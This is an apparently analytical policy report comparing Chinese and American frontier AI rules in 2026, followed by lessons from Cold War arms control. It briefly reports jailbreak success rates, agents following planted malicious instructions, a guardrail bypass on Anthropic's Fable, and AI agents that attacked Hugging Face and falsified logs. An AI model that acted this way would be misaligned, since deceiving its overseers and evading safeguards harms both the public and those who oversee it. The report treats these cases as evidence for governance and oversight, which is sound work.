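| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
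| Through an app, website, programming interface or online software | Not an export of the model |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| On servers abroad | An export that needs a licence |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | An export that may get an automatic licence |
| Through a new open-source release | An export that may get an automatic licence |
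| From an earlier open-source release or published paper | Outside the controls |

The ministry describes the automatic licence as nearly equivalent to "export on filing". This is generous to open-source developers, but a new open-weight release would still have to go through a government procedure. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to publish their next large models quickly, because releases made before the rule took effect would be exempt from that procedure. Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that none of the exceptions is certain until the final catalogue and its procedures are published.

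WAICO members would get extra help with technology exports for training, sharing and joint rule-making, so Beijing could use the licensing system to reward countries that joined.

### Registration and the final catalogue

The ministries began collecting information before the catalogue was final. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance, including deals already under way. The duty applies when a company sells the technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control. The commerce ministry can add other cases by notice. The exporter must identify itself, the recipient, the country, the technology and its use, and estimate the value of the deal.

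Registration gives the government a record of who is exporting what but is not a licence, and exporters have to decide for themselves whether they must register, according to the ministry's answers published by ITHome. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim register, and thinks officials want the data to help decide what to license. The form also asks about exports made without a contract, which could mean open-source releases or code shared between branches of the same company.

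The rule on foreign ownership covers cases like Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and Beijing had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new catalogue, officials could stop a similar sale by refusing an export licence.

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November 2026, and there was no sign by early December that the ministries had adopted it. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), published two days after the deadline, describes the controls as proposed. So does Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), published on 20 November, which describes the scope of both the controls and the registration duty as unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*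 (2026) is dated 3 December and also refers to a proposal, but the firm may have written it before the comment period ended. Until the final version takes effect, companies have to register but don't need the new licences.

### Safety or industrial protection

The commerce ministry says the draft AI export controls are meant to keep the technology safe and under human control. As an example, it cites software that uses AI to write malicious code and alter it to avoid detection. The draft would prohibit exports of this software, which terrorists or other hostile groups could use against power grids, defence systems or government networks. It would restrict exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws, which defenders also need. It would also ban the export of certain biomedical technologies involving disease-causing microbes. A shared authority would address these same dangers, and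 a ban on selling such tools abroad would probably cost Chinese companies little.

Much of the rest looks more like an effort to protect industry. The draft would restrict designs for AI chips made with 14-nanometre or more advanced techniques, and for some memory chips. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say the revision is meant to protect national security and prevent the outflow of core technologies. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that Beijing was targeting industries in which China had a growing edge. Beijing has also used the catalogue as a bargaining tool before. In 2020 it added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business.

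ChinaTalk sorts the AI items into those that mainly protect intellectual property and those that mainly protect the state, and puts frontier models in the first group. The exceptions to the export rules support this classification. A foreigner seeking a powerful model's help with a cyberattack could still use it online, because online access isn't an export. A company could also publish its model's weights with an automatic licence, after which nobody could recall them. These exceptions make more sense if the government wants to keep unpublished methods and ownership of the companies in China while its models spread than if it mainly fears the models themselves.

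State security explains some items better than either motive. Akin notes that the draft would prohibit exports of certain systems that check whether media is genuine with at least 95% accuracy. Such systems protect people from deepfakes, so withholding them doesn't make other countries safer. But Beijing may not want foreign intelligence services to learn how its detectors work.

Even the safety items would restrain Chinese developers only when they sent technology abroad. A company could train a model with 10²⁷ calculations and use it throughout its own business in China without breaking the proposed rule. The open-source licence is the only part that could become a real check on releases. If officials decided a model was too dangerous to publish, they could stop granting the licence automatically and block the release, a power they don't clearly have today.

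### What Chinese developers do

Some Chinese companies have voluntarily promised to test their models for dangerous abilities. Zhipu (Z.ai) and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised that by the Paris summit in February 2025 it would publish a framework with thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate commitments, arranged by a Chinese industry alliance, that included testing models for safety.

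Despite the promises, METR found no Chinese company among the 12 that had published frontier safety policies by December 2025.

The most detailed Chinese framework from that period came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI. Published in July 2025, it uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks a developer should not accept. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its development or deployment. The laboratory also tested a range of Chinese and foreign models for abilities such as cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and deception. None crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the one for biological and chemical risks. The framework and tests are close to what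 the best American laboratories do, but the laboratory cannot make DeepSeek or Moonshot follow its framework.

DeepSeek published some safety results when its paper on R1 appeared in Nature in September 2025. Its researchers rated the model's own safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They found that an added filtering system made the service safer, but people who download the weights get the model without the filter.

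Outside testers have usually found Chinese safeguards weak. In September 2025 CAISI reported that, under a common jailbreak, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. CAISI is not a neutral judge, but researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had found something similar in January 2025, when the original R1 complied with all 50 harmful prompts they tried. Weak safeguards were not limited to Chinese models, since Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, complied with 96% of the prompts, although OpenAI's o1-preview complied with only 26%.

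The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, graded eight companies in December 2025. Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, as did Meta and xAI, and Alibaba got a D−. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. The institute relies heavily on what companies publish, so a developer that tests its models thoroughly but keeps the results private would score badly.

These results are old for such a fast-moving field, but Kimi K3's safeguards still failed in the joint British and American test of July 2026. No Chinese rule in force at the time required Moonshot to test for that weakness before publishing the weights.

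## How Chinese and American rules differ

No U.S. federal law would have required Moonshot to run such a test either. Only a few states have binding rules on frontier models. The federal government has a voluntary review whose terms are secret. It also has export controls, which the Trump administration used in June 2026 to force two American models off the market.

### The federal review

Trump ordered the review on 2 June 2026 in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He had called off signing a nearly identical draft in late May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others objected, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

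Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and officials help choose those partners. The order does not allow officials to create a compulsory licence or give companies any rights they can claim in court. The review does not cover biological weapons or loss of control. According to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, the Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, tests for biological and chemical dangers, but only under voluntary agreements with developers.

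The order left the details to a framework, which officials finished on 31 July. They then told a handful of companies that they would not publish it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry concern that other companies won't volunteer for a review they know so little about. According to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the non-profit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for the text, the list of participants and the legal basis. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

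Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long used published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise publish thresholds for AI and keep their assessment methods secret.

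### Eighteen days without Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying.

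Fable is Mythos with extra guardrails for public use. Amazon had found a way round those guardrails, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic replied that the trick was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models. The department lifted the ban on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with officials on the security of future releases and to tell the government about malicious activity involving its models. The department kept the right to bring the ban back, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

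On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It got permission for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need approval in practice, whatever the June order says about licences. The think tank opposes Trump, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also described a "de facto licensing regime" to Semafor. They are right about how the largest companies now behave, but a company that released a closed model without asking would break no law unless the Commerce Department had already sent it an order like the one Anthropic received.

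On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The Associated Press called it an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

### State laws and the new Congress

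California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. Every three months they must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from using their models internally, but the state does not approve or reject models.

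New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Illinois law also takes effect in January 2027, and its audits begin a year later.

Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel those laws. Congress could override them by statute but had not done so by the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026).

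The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and take over in January. The June order and the other executive actions remain in force, according to *AI After The Midterms* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker. The main bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The original version would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one and to extend incident reporting. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

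The bill could fail even with Obernolte's support, because Democrats lack the 60 votes needed to end a Senate filibuster and the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The state laws will probably remain the main binding American rules on frontier models well into 2027.

### The two systems compared

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who regulates | The CAC, together with other ministries | No single regulator; several federal agencies and the states |
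| What triggers a duty | Offering the public a service that could influence opinion | In California and soon New York, training above 10²⁶ operations; federally, a direct order |
| Testing before release | Compulsory tests by the company and officials, mostly of content | Voluntary federal tests of dangerous abilities; in California, a published summary of the company's own assessments |
| Incident reporting | Within four hours for fairly serious cybersecurity incidents | Within 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; 72 hours in New York from January; no general federal duty |
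| Political content | Services must uphold "Core Socialist Values" | No general rule; the federal government wants "unbiased" models for its own use |
| Open-weight models | No specific rule on release; export licences proposed | Outside the federal framework; state laws apply above their thresholds |
| Penalties | Warnings, suspension, and fines of up to 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law | Up to $1 million per violation in California; prison for wilful breaches of export controls |
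| Publicity of the rules | Measures, test standards and lists of filed services are public | State laws are public; the federal framework is secret |
| Recourse to courts | Companies can challenge a decision, but courts can't strike down a departmental measure | Independent courts, with limited review of export decisions |

Surprisingly, a Chinese company can look up the pass mark for its chatbot, while an American company outside the group that officials briefed can't find out what the federal review involves. Chinese officials still have a lot of discretion, because they choose their own test questions and rarely explain a refusal in public.

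American companies and citizens have much better access to courts than Chinese ones do. Protect Democracy can sue four agencies for a document, and Anthropic has fought the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. A Chinese developer could sue the CAC in theory, but the Communist Party controls the courts, and the developer will need the CAC's approval for its next service. The American advantage is smaller for export controls, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most judicial review. Anthropic could still have claimed that the June order violated the Constitution, but it negotiated and got its models back in under three weeks.

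### One model under both systems

Suppose two companies, one in San Francisco and one in Hangzhou, each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations and publish its weights in January 2027. Both companies meet California's revenue threshold, and no other rules change before then. The Hangzhou model would use ten times the training compute of the largest Chinese model released by October 2026.

Neither company has to notify its government before training begins. President Biden's 2023 order required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. California will have the San Francisco company's general safety plan but may know nothing about this run. Neither government has an AI rule it could use to forbid the training.

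But Washington can make the Hangzhou run very difficult. The November rule lets a Chinese company rent about 760 H100 chips abroad without a licence. At full speed, those chips would take more than eight years to train this model. The company would have to use chips in China or find a supplier that ignored the rule.

Both companies then use their models internally for several months. The San Francisco company has to assess whether its model could escape control and include the result in its next summary for California, so one state office would know something about the danger. That office could fine the company, through the state's attorney general, for failing to report, but could not order it to stop using the model. Beijing might learn nothing at this stage, since the CAC's rules exempt internal use.

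Before the release, the San Francisco company can skip the 30-day federal review because the framework is for closed models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It might still ask CAISI to test the model. It has to publish its summary of risks, so the American and Chinese governments and everyone else would learn roughly what it found.

If the Hangzhou company only publishes the weights, it doesn't have to file with the CAC. If it also opens a chatbot, officials will examine the training data and the answers, and can stop the chatbot from launching. They would learn how the model discusses Chinese history, but perhaps not whether it can break into a power grid. The company may also have to register the release as an export. Because the model is over the 10²⁶ threshold, the company would also need a licence if the ministries had adopted the draft export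 controls by then, and Beijing could refuse it.

Washington could try to stop the American release with an order like the one Anthropic received. Nobody can post a file on the internet for Americans only, so a ban on foreign access would in effect ban publication. The order would have to come before the upload, because American export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can already download. The company would also have a serious constitutional argument, because a federal appeals court held in 2000, in a case about encryption exports, that the First Amendment protects source code. The courts haven't settled whether it also protects model weights, which are long lists of numbers that nobody can read as an argument or an instruction.

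Neither government can recall either model after publication. The CAC can order Chinese websites to delete the files and close chatbots that use them, but it has no control over copies abroad. Axios reports that the federal framework explicitly exempts released open models. According to the Center for American Progress, American officials had not restricted Chinese models by September 2026, though they had considered measures such as making American companies that host them liable for security breaches.

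### What the two governments could join

Incident reporting would be the easiest function for the two countries to share. Each government would collect reports under its own law and pass some of them to the other through the incident channel. California's emergency office is already allowed to share reports with the federal government, so the United States could start before Congress passed a federal reporting law. Anthropic's promise in June to report malicious activity gives the Commerce Department another source of reports.

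The two countries would first need a common definition of an incident, because their present rules cover different events and would produce few comparable reports to exchange. California requires a report when loss of control causes death or injury. It also requires one when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, except in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs, so OpenAI might have had to report them under the second rule, though its lawyers could have disputed that. Chinese reporting rules focus more on data leaks, network failures and banned content.

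The two governments could also agree on tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen, and each run them on its own companies' models. CAISI already does similar work, and China's industry ministry could add these tests to a benchmark it is building. Neither government would need a new law for this, although American companies could decline to take part. The governments couldn't use the NSA's benchmark, because it is classified and Washington won't show it to Beijing. Conner (2026) also asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the secret framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, Washington would have to change it before Chinese testers could examine an unreleased American model.

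The United States and China could not share content rules. The First Amendment would prevent Congress from requiring American chatbots to uphold socialist values or any other official ideology, and the Chinese government will not give up political control of Chinese chatbots.

Joint licensing would be almost as difficult. No federal statute clearly allows the US government to license AI models, so Congress would have to create that power and then share it with a rival. A Chinese official could then block an American publication. China already decides which chatbots reach its public, but it would have to let Americans take part in decisions that are partly about censorship. The two governments might agree on a licence that covers only dangerous abilities, but each would still need new legislation.

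Joint enforcement would go further, because officials of one country would exercise power over companies in the other. In the United States, inspections of private property normally require consent or a warrant. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Beijing could approve requests case by case, but inspectors who needed approval each time would have little independent authority.

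### Does China restrict its companies less?

Chinese companies need a filing number for the AI services they offer to the public, while American companies need no such number. So when Trump argues that regulation would help China take the lead, he is wrong to imply that Chinese companies offering public services face no comparable restrictions.

Trump's argument is stronger for catastrophic risks. At the beginning of December 2026, China only advised developers to guard against loss of control, while California required large developers to assess the risk. Beijing is also not publicly known to have withdrawn a frontier model over its hacking ability, as Washington did with Mythos. But the American duties are light, mainly publishing plans and reporting, and Trump's own administration imposed the Mythos ban. A company worried about falling behind China would probably lose more time to another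 such ban than to California's paperwork.

### What a treaty would need

Trump could agree to exchange incident reports or test methods on his own authority, as he did with the September channel, and a later president could end the arrangement just as easily. A joint body with binding powers would almost certainly need the approval of Congress. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, or 67 if all of them vote. Even with all 56 Democrats in favor, a treaty would still need 11 Republicans. The president could instead ask both chambers to pass the agreement as an ordinary law, which needs only a majority in each, but it would first need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

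Congress would probably also have to pass a law to carry out the treaty, giving an American agency the power to inspect data centres, demand records and fine companies. Congress could not simply leave later decisions to the joint body. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that decisions by the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, were not binding law in American courts, and warned that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions about delegating power to an international body. If an AI council lowered the limit on training compute, an American agency would therefore have to turn the new limit into a domestic rule, which companies could challenge. A valid treaty or federal statute would override any conflicting state law.

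In China, the State Council would negotiate the treaty and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress would ratify it, as required for any treaty that conflicts with Chinese law. The committee can also amend most laws, including the Data Security Law, so it could remove the legal obstacles to foreign inspectors within months. It rarely opposes the Party leadership, and Xi's consent would matter far more than the vote. The CAC and other ministries would then have to extend their rules to cover internal use of models and the publication of weights. If a joint body relied on the present filing system, it would first learn of a dangerous model when the developer wanted to release a chatbot to the public.

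## What Cold War arms control shows about rivals sharing authority

The United States and the Soviet Union signed many agreements on dangerous weapons but never gave a joint body the power to overrule either of them. They came closest to sharing authority in 1988, when each began to let the other's inspectors into its missile bases and factories. This mutual inspection is the fourth of the six levels of joint arrangement. An American plan of 1946 would have gone further, to joint ownership, but it failed within a year.

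| Arrangement | What Washington and Moscow shared | How they checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Ownership of all dangerous nuclear work | An international authority would have run the plants | Never adopted |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 1957 | Votes on a board that mostly supervises other countries | The agency's inspectors | Still operating |
| Hotline, 1963 | A direct line between the two capitals | Nothing to check | Still operating |
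| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | A promise to test only underground | Each side's own instruments | Both continued testing underground |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Rules of conduct and a yearly meeting | Each navy could see the other's ships | Fewer dangerous encounters |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | A commission for complaints | Satellites | The United States left in 2002 |
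| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A ban | None | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Access to each other's missile sites | Inspectors and satellites | 2,692 missiles destroyed; the United States left in 2019 |

### A plan to own the dangerous work

In January 1946, five months after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, the US government asked a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson how the world could control atomic energy. The committee gave the question to five consultants, including their chairman, David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, rejected the obvious answer, a ban on the bomb enforced by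 inspectors.

Uranium goes through nearly the same mines and plants whether it ends up in a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have had to work out what each country intended. One uranium separation plant would have needed about 300 inspectors, who would have had to question staff of every rank and track where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that able people would take such a dreary job, or that any country would tolerate the inspectors. They also pointed out that inspectors who did no research of their own would not recognise a new kind of factory.

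The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium, run every dangerous plant and be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because any uranium mine that didn't belong to the authority would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage by seizing those on its territory if the arrangement collapsed.

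The plan was possible because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants were right about that but wrong on two other points. They expected to supply reactors with "denatured" fuel that could not be used in bombs, which is technically impossible, as Zaidi and Dafoe note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They also thought nobody would reproduce fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, in the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. Control of uranium would still have worked, because a hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off.

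The consultants had allowed for such surprises by making the authority responsible for redrawing the line between safe and dangerous work. The authority would have needed to know more than any government to do this well, and Goldstein and Salib want their joint AI laboratory to stay ahead of all others for the same reason. The line would move much faster in AI, because developers need less computation each year to reach the same level of ability.

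### Inspection, disarmament and the veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch kept the proposed authority but, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, left mining and refining to private companies. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he also demanded swift punishment for violators. He warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, leaving no time for long debates. He therefore argued that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union, should lose their veto in such cases.

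The American and Soviet plans put the main steps in opposite order. Baruch wanted the authority in operation before the United States stopped making bombs and disposed of its existing ones. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing a treaty to ban the weapons. National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that month, says countries would have had to destroy their bombs within three months and pass laws to punish violations within six.

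Either order would have left one country exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a survey of its uranium while the United States kept its bombs. If the Americans had then abandoned the plan, they would have lost almost nothing and learned a great deal. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its only atomic weapons in reliance on a promise.

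The same problem could arise with AI. If Washington offered to relax its chip controls only after Chinese laboratories had opened to inspection, Beijing would probably see a trap. Washington would not want to deliver the chips first. If both countries have something similar to give up, they can do it in small matching steps. The United States and the Soviet Union could not do this in 1946 because only the United States had the bomb.

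The dispute over the veto received more attention than it deserved. Baruch's final text, which Gromyko cabled to Moscow (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946), asked the permanent members to agree not to shield a violator. The Soviet Union had good reason to fear majority decisions because it was heavily outnumbered at the UN. But Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless in practice, since the only real punishment for a great power would have been war. Baruch would have lost little by conceding the point.

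Letting the Soviet Union keep its veto would not have saved the Baruch Plan. The American ambassador in Moscow thought the real issue was inspection (Smith, 1946, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*). In public, the Soviet government softened its position on inspection. In August 1946 Gromyko said its importance was "greatly exaggerated" (Papers Past, *Atomic Energy Control*), but by November Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, where he would have had a veto. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center), which is based on documents from Stalin's files, cautions that he may not have wanted any agreement. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

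On 30 December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, in *1946*). The Soviet veto in the Security Council made the vote meaningless. According to the US Energy Department's history, published by OSTI, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan failed for several reasons, any one of which would have been enough. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb to deter the large Soviet army in Europe, and were sure the United States would stay ahead for years. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. By 1959 the two countries together had more than 10,000 nuclear warheads, up from fewer than 20 in 1947.

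### The IAEA

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed something more modest, an agency that would help countries use atomic energy peacefully. That agency, the IAEA, began work in 1957 with both the United States and the Soviet Union as members. Under its statute, it checks that the materials and equipment it supplies don't serve any military purpose. It can apply these checks, known as safeguards, to a country's other nuclear activities only if the country asks. It must also respect the sovereign rights of states, and it owns none of its members' plants.

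Under the IAEA's statute, the outgoing board each year gives seats on the next board to the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. A seat gives a country influence but no veto. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests a similar arrangement for AI, with permanent seats or extra votes for the leading countries.

The agency's inspectors became much more important with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. It requires every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. Governments declare what they have, and inspectors weigh and sample it, seal containers and install cameras to detect whether enough for a bomb (about 8 kilograms of plutonium) has gone missing. In Iraq, inspectors had been checking what the government declared, and discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War that it had been running a large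 secret weapons programme, partly at a site they visited regularly. Since 1997 an extra protocol has given inspectors access to undeclared places too, but only in countries that choose to sign it.

Barnard and colleagues thought inspection was hopeless as long as governments owned the plants. They were too pessimistic, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons eighty years later. But the IAEA mostly inspected countries much weaker than the two superpowers. Washington and Moscow both supported inspections throughout the Cold War because inspections restrained other countries. The IAEA's record is therefore good evidence that the United States and China could jointly stop other countries from building dangerous AI, but weak evidence that they could restrain each other.

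### The hotline and the test ban

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's letters took almost 12 hours to reach President Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter line, which gave each side time to translate and think. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the USS Liberty. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading for the area were only going to help the ship. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was joining the war.

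The hotline worked because neither government gave anything up and both wanted to avoid an accidental war. The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 has the same advantages, but it would be harder to use because an American president might not know what a runaway AI system was doing, or that it was American, whereas Johnson knew where his aircraft were going.

The missile crisis also revived talks on banning nuclear tests. Explosions in the air can be detected from far away, but in the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. They asked for 20 visits a year in 1960 and seven by early 1963, while the Soviet Union offered two or three. Khrushchev said he had persuaded his ministers to accept three because he thought that would settle the matter, and he felt cheated when the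 Americans wanted more.

Three inspections a year might have deterred cheating nearly as well as seven, since a country planning a secret test could not know which tremor the inspectors would choose. But Khrushchev saw inspectors as spies, and Kennedy needed a number the Senate would accept. They solved the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty of August 1963, which banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where each country could detect violations by itself. The treaty ended most radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race, and the United States carried out more tests after it than before.

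Most superpower agreements left out whatever would have needed inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why with a model in which one country might arm in secret while another watches. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cheater gives up 1 point to work in secret for a year and has a 10% chance of producing a weapon worth 60 points. Cheating then gains 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5 points on average. Suppose the agreement itself is worth 10 points to the cheater, which it loses if the other country catches it or if the weapon works and everyone finds out. Cheating brings no net gain if the chance of losing those 10 points is at least one half. The other country must therefore catch about 45% of the attempts that have not yet produced a weapon, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45 is just over 0.5.

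If satellites and spies catch only 30%, the countries need inspectors as well. But inspectors may learn where a base is vulnerable or how weak an army is. If that knowledge would help the inspecting country win a war, the other country may be safer with no agreement. Sometimes no level of access is both enough for one side and safe for the other, so no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman found this conflict between transparency and security in nearly every superpower negotiation. They also apply it to Iraq after 1991, which obstructed inspectors even when it had little to hide, because it feared the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

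### Ships and satellites

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and in May 1967 Soviet destroyers twice scraped the USS Walker in the Sea of Japan. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 forbade ships to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. It also required them to signal their movements and to warn other vessels a few days before dangerous exercises. Officers from the two navies met each year to review incidents.

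Neither navy gave up any ships, and both could see immediately whether the other was following the rules. Sailors, who had a personal interest in avoiding collisions, ran the yearly meetings in private. The meetings continued with little interruption through the tense early 1980s. But the agreement couldn't settle political disputes. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, because the governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

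The ABM Treaty, signed the day after the naval agreement, limited defences against nuclear missiles. Governments sign such treaties for several reasons at once. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three of these reasons, disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued a mixture of them in the ABM Treaty. An American president could therefore support an AI agreement partly because it favoured the United States, as long as it also offered China something.

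Each country checked compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. They took their complaints to a Standing Consultative Commission, which met in Geneva at least twice a year and kept its proceedings secret. The commission held no votes and could not order anything, but it could deal with misunderstandings and minor violations before they became public quarrels. In the mid-1970s the Americans complained that the Soviet Union was using an air-defence radar in missile-defence tests, and the practice soon stopped. The Soviets complained about shelters that hid American missile silos from satellites, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller.

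The commission could do nothing about a deliberate violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the borders where the treaty allowed such radars. Moscow insisted for years that the radar was for tracking spacecraft. In 1989 it finally agreed to dismantle the radar, and then admitted breaking the treaty. National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is generally slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. The Krasnoyarsk case partly supports this, since the United States stayed in the treaty throughout. But American patience also worked, because the Soviet Union never finished the radar.

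A commission of this kind would suit the AI dialogue. Its members could discuss whether a reported accident met the threshold for notification, or whether a new kind of model fell under an existing rule. But they would often have much weaker evidence to discuss than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1972, when both had satellites that could photograph a missile silo.

### Inspectors at the missile factories

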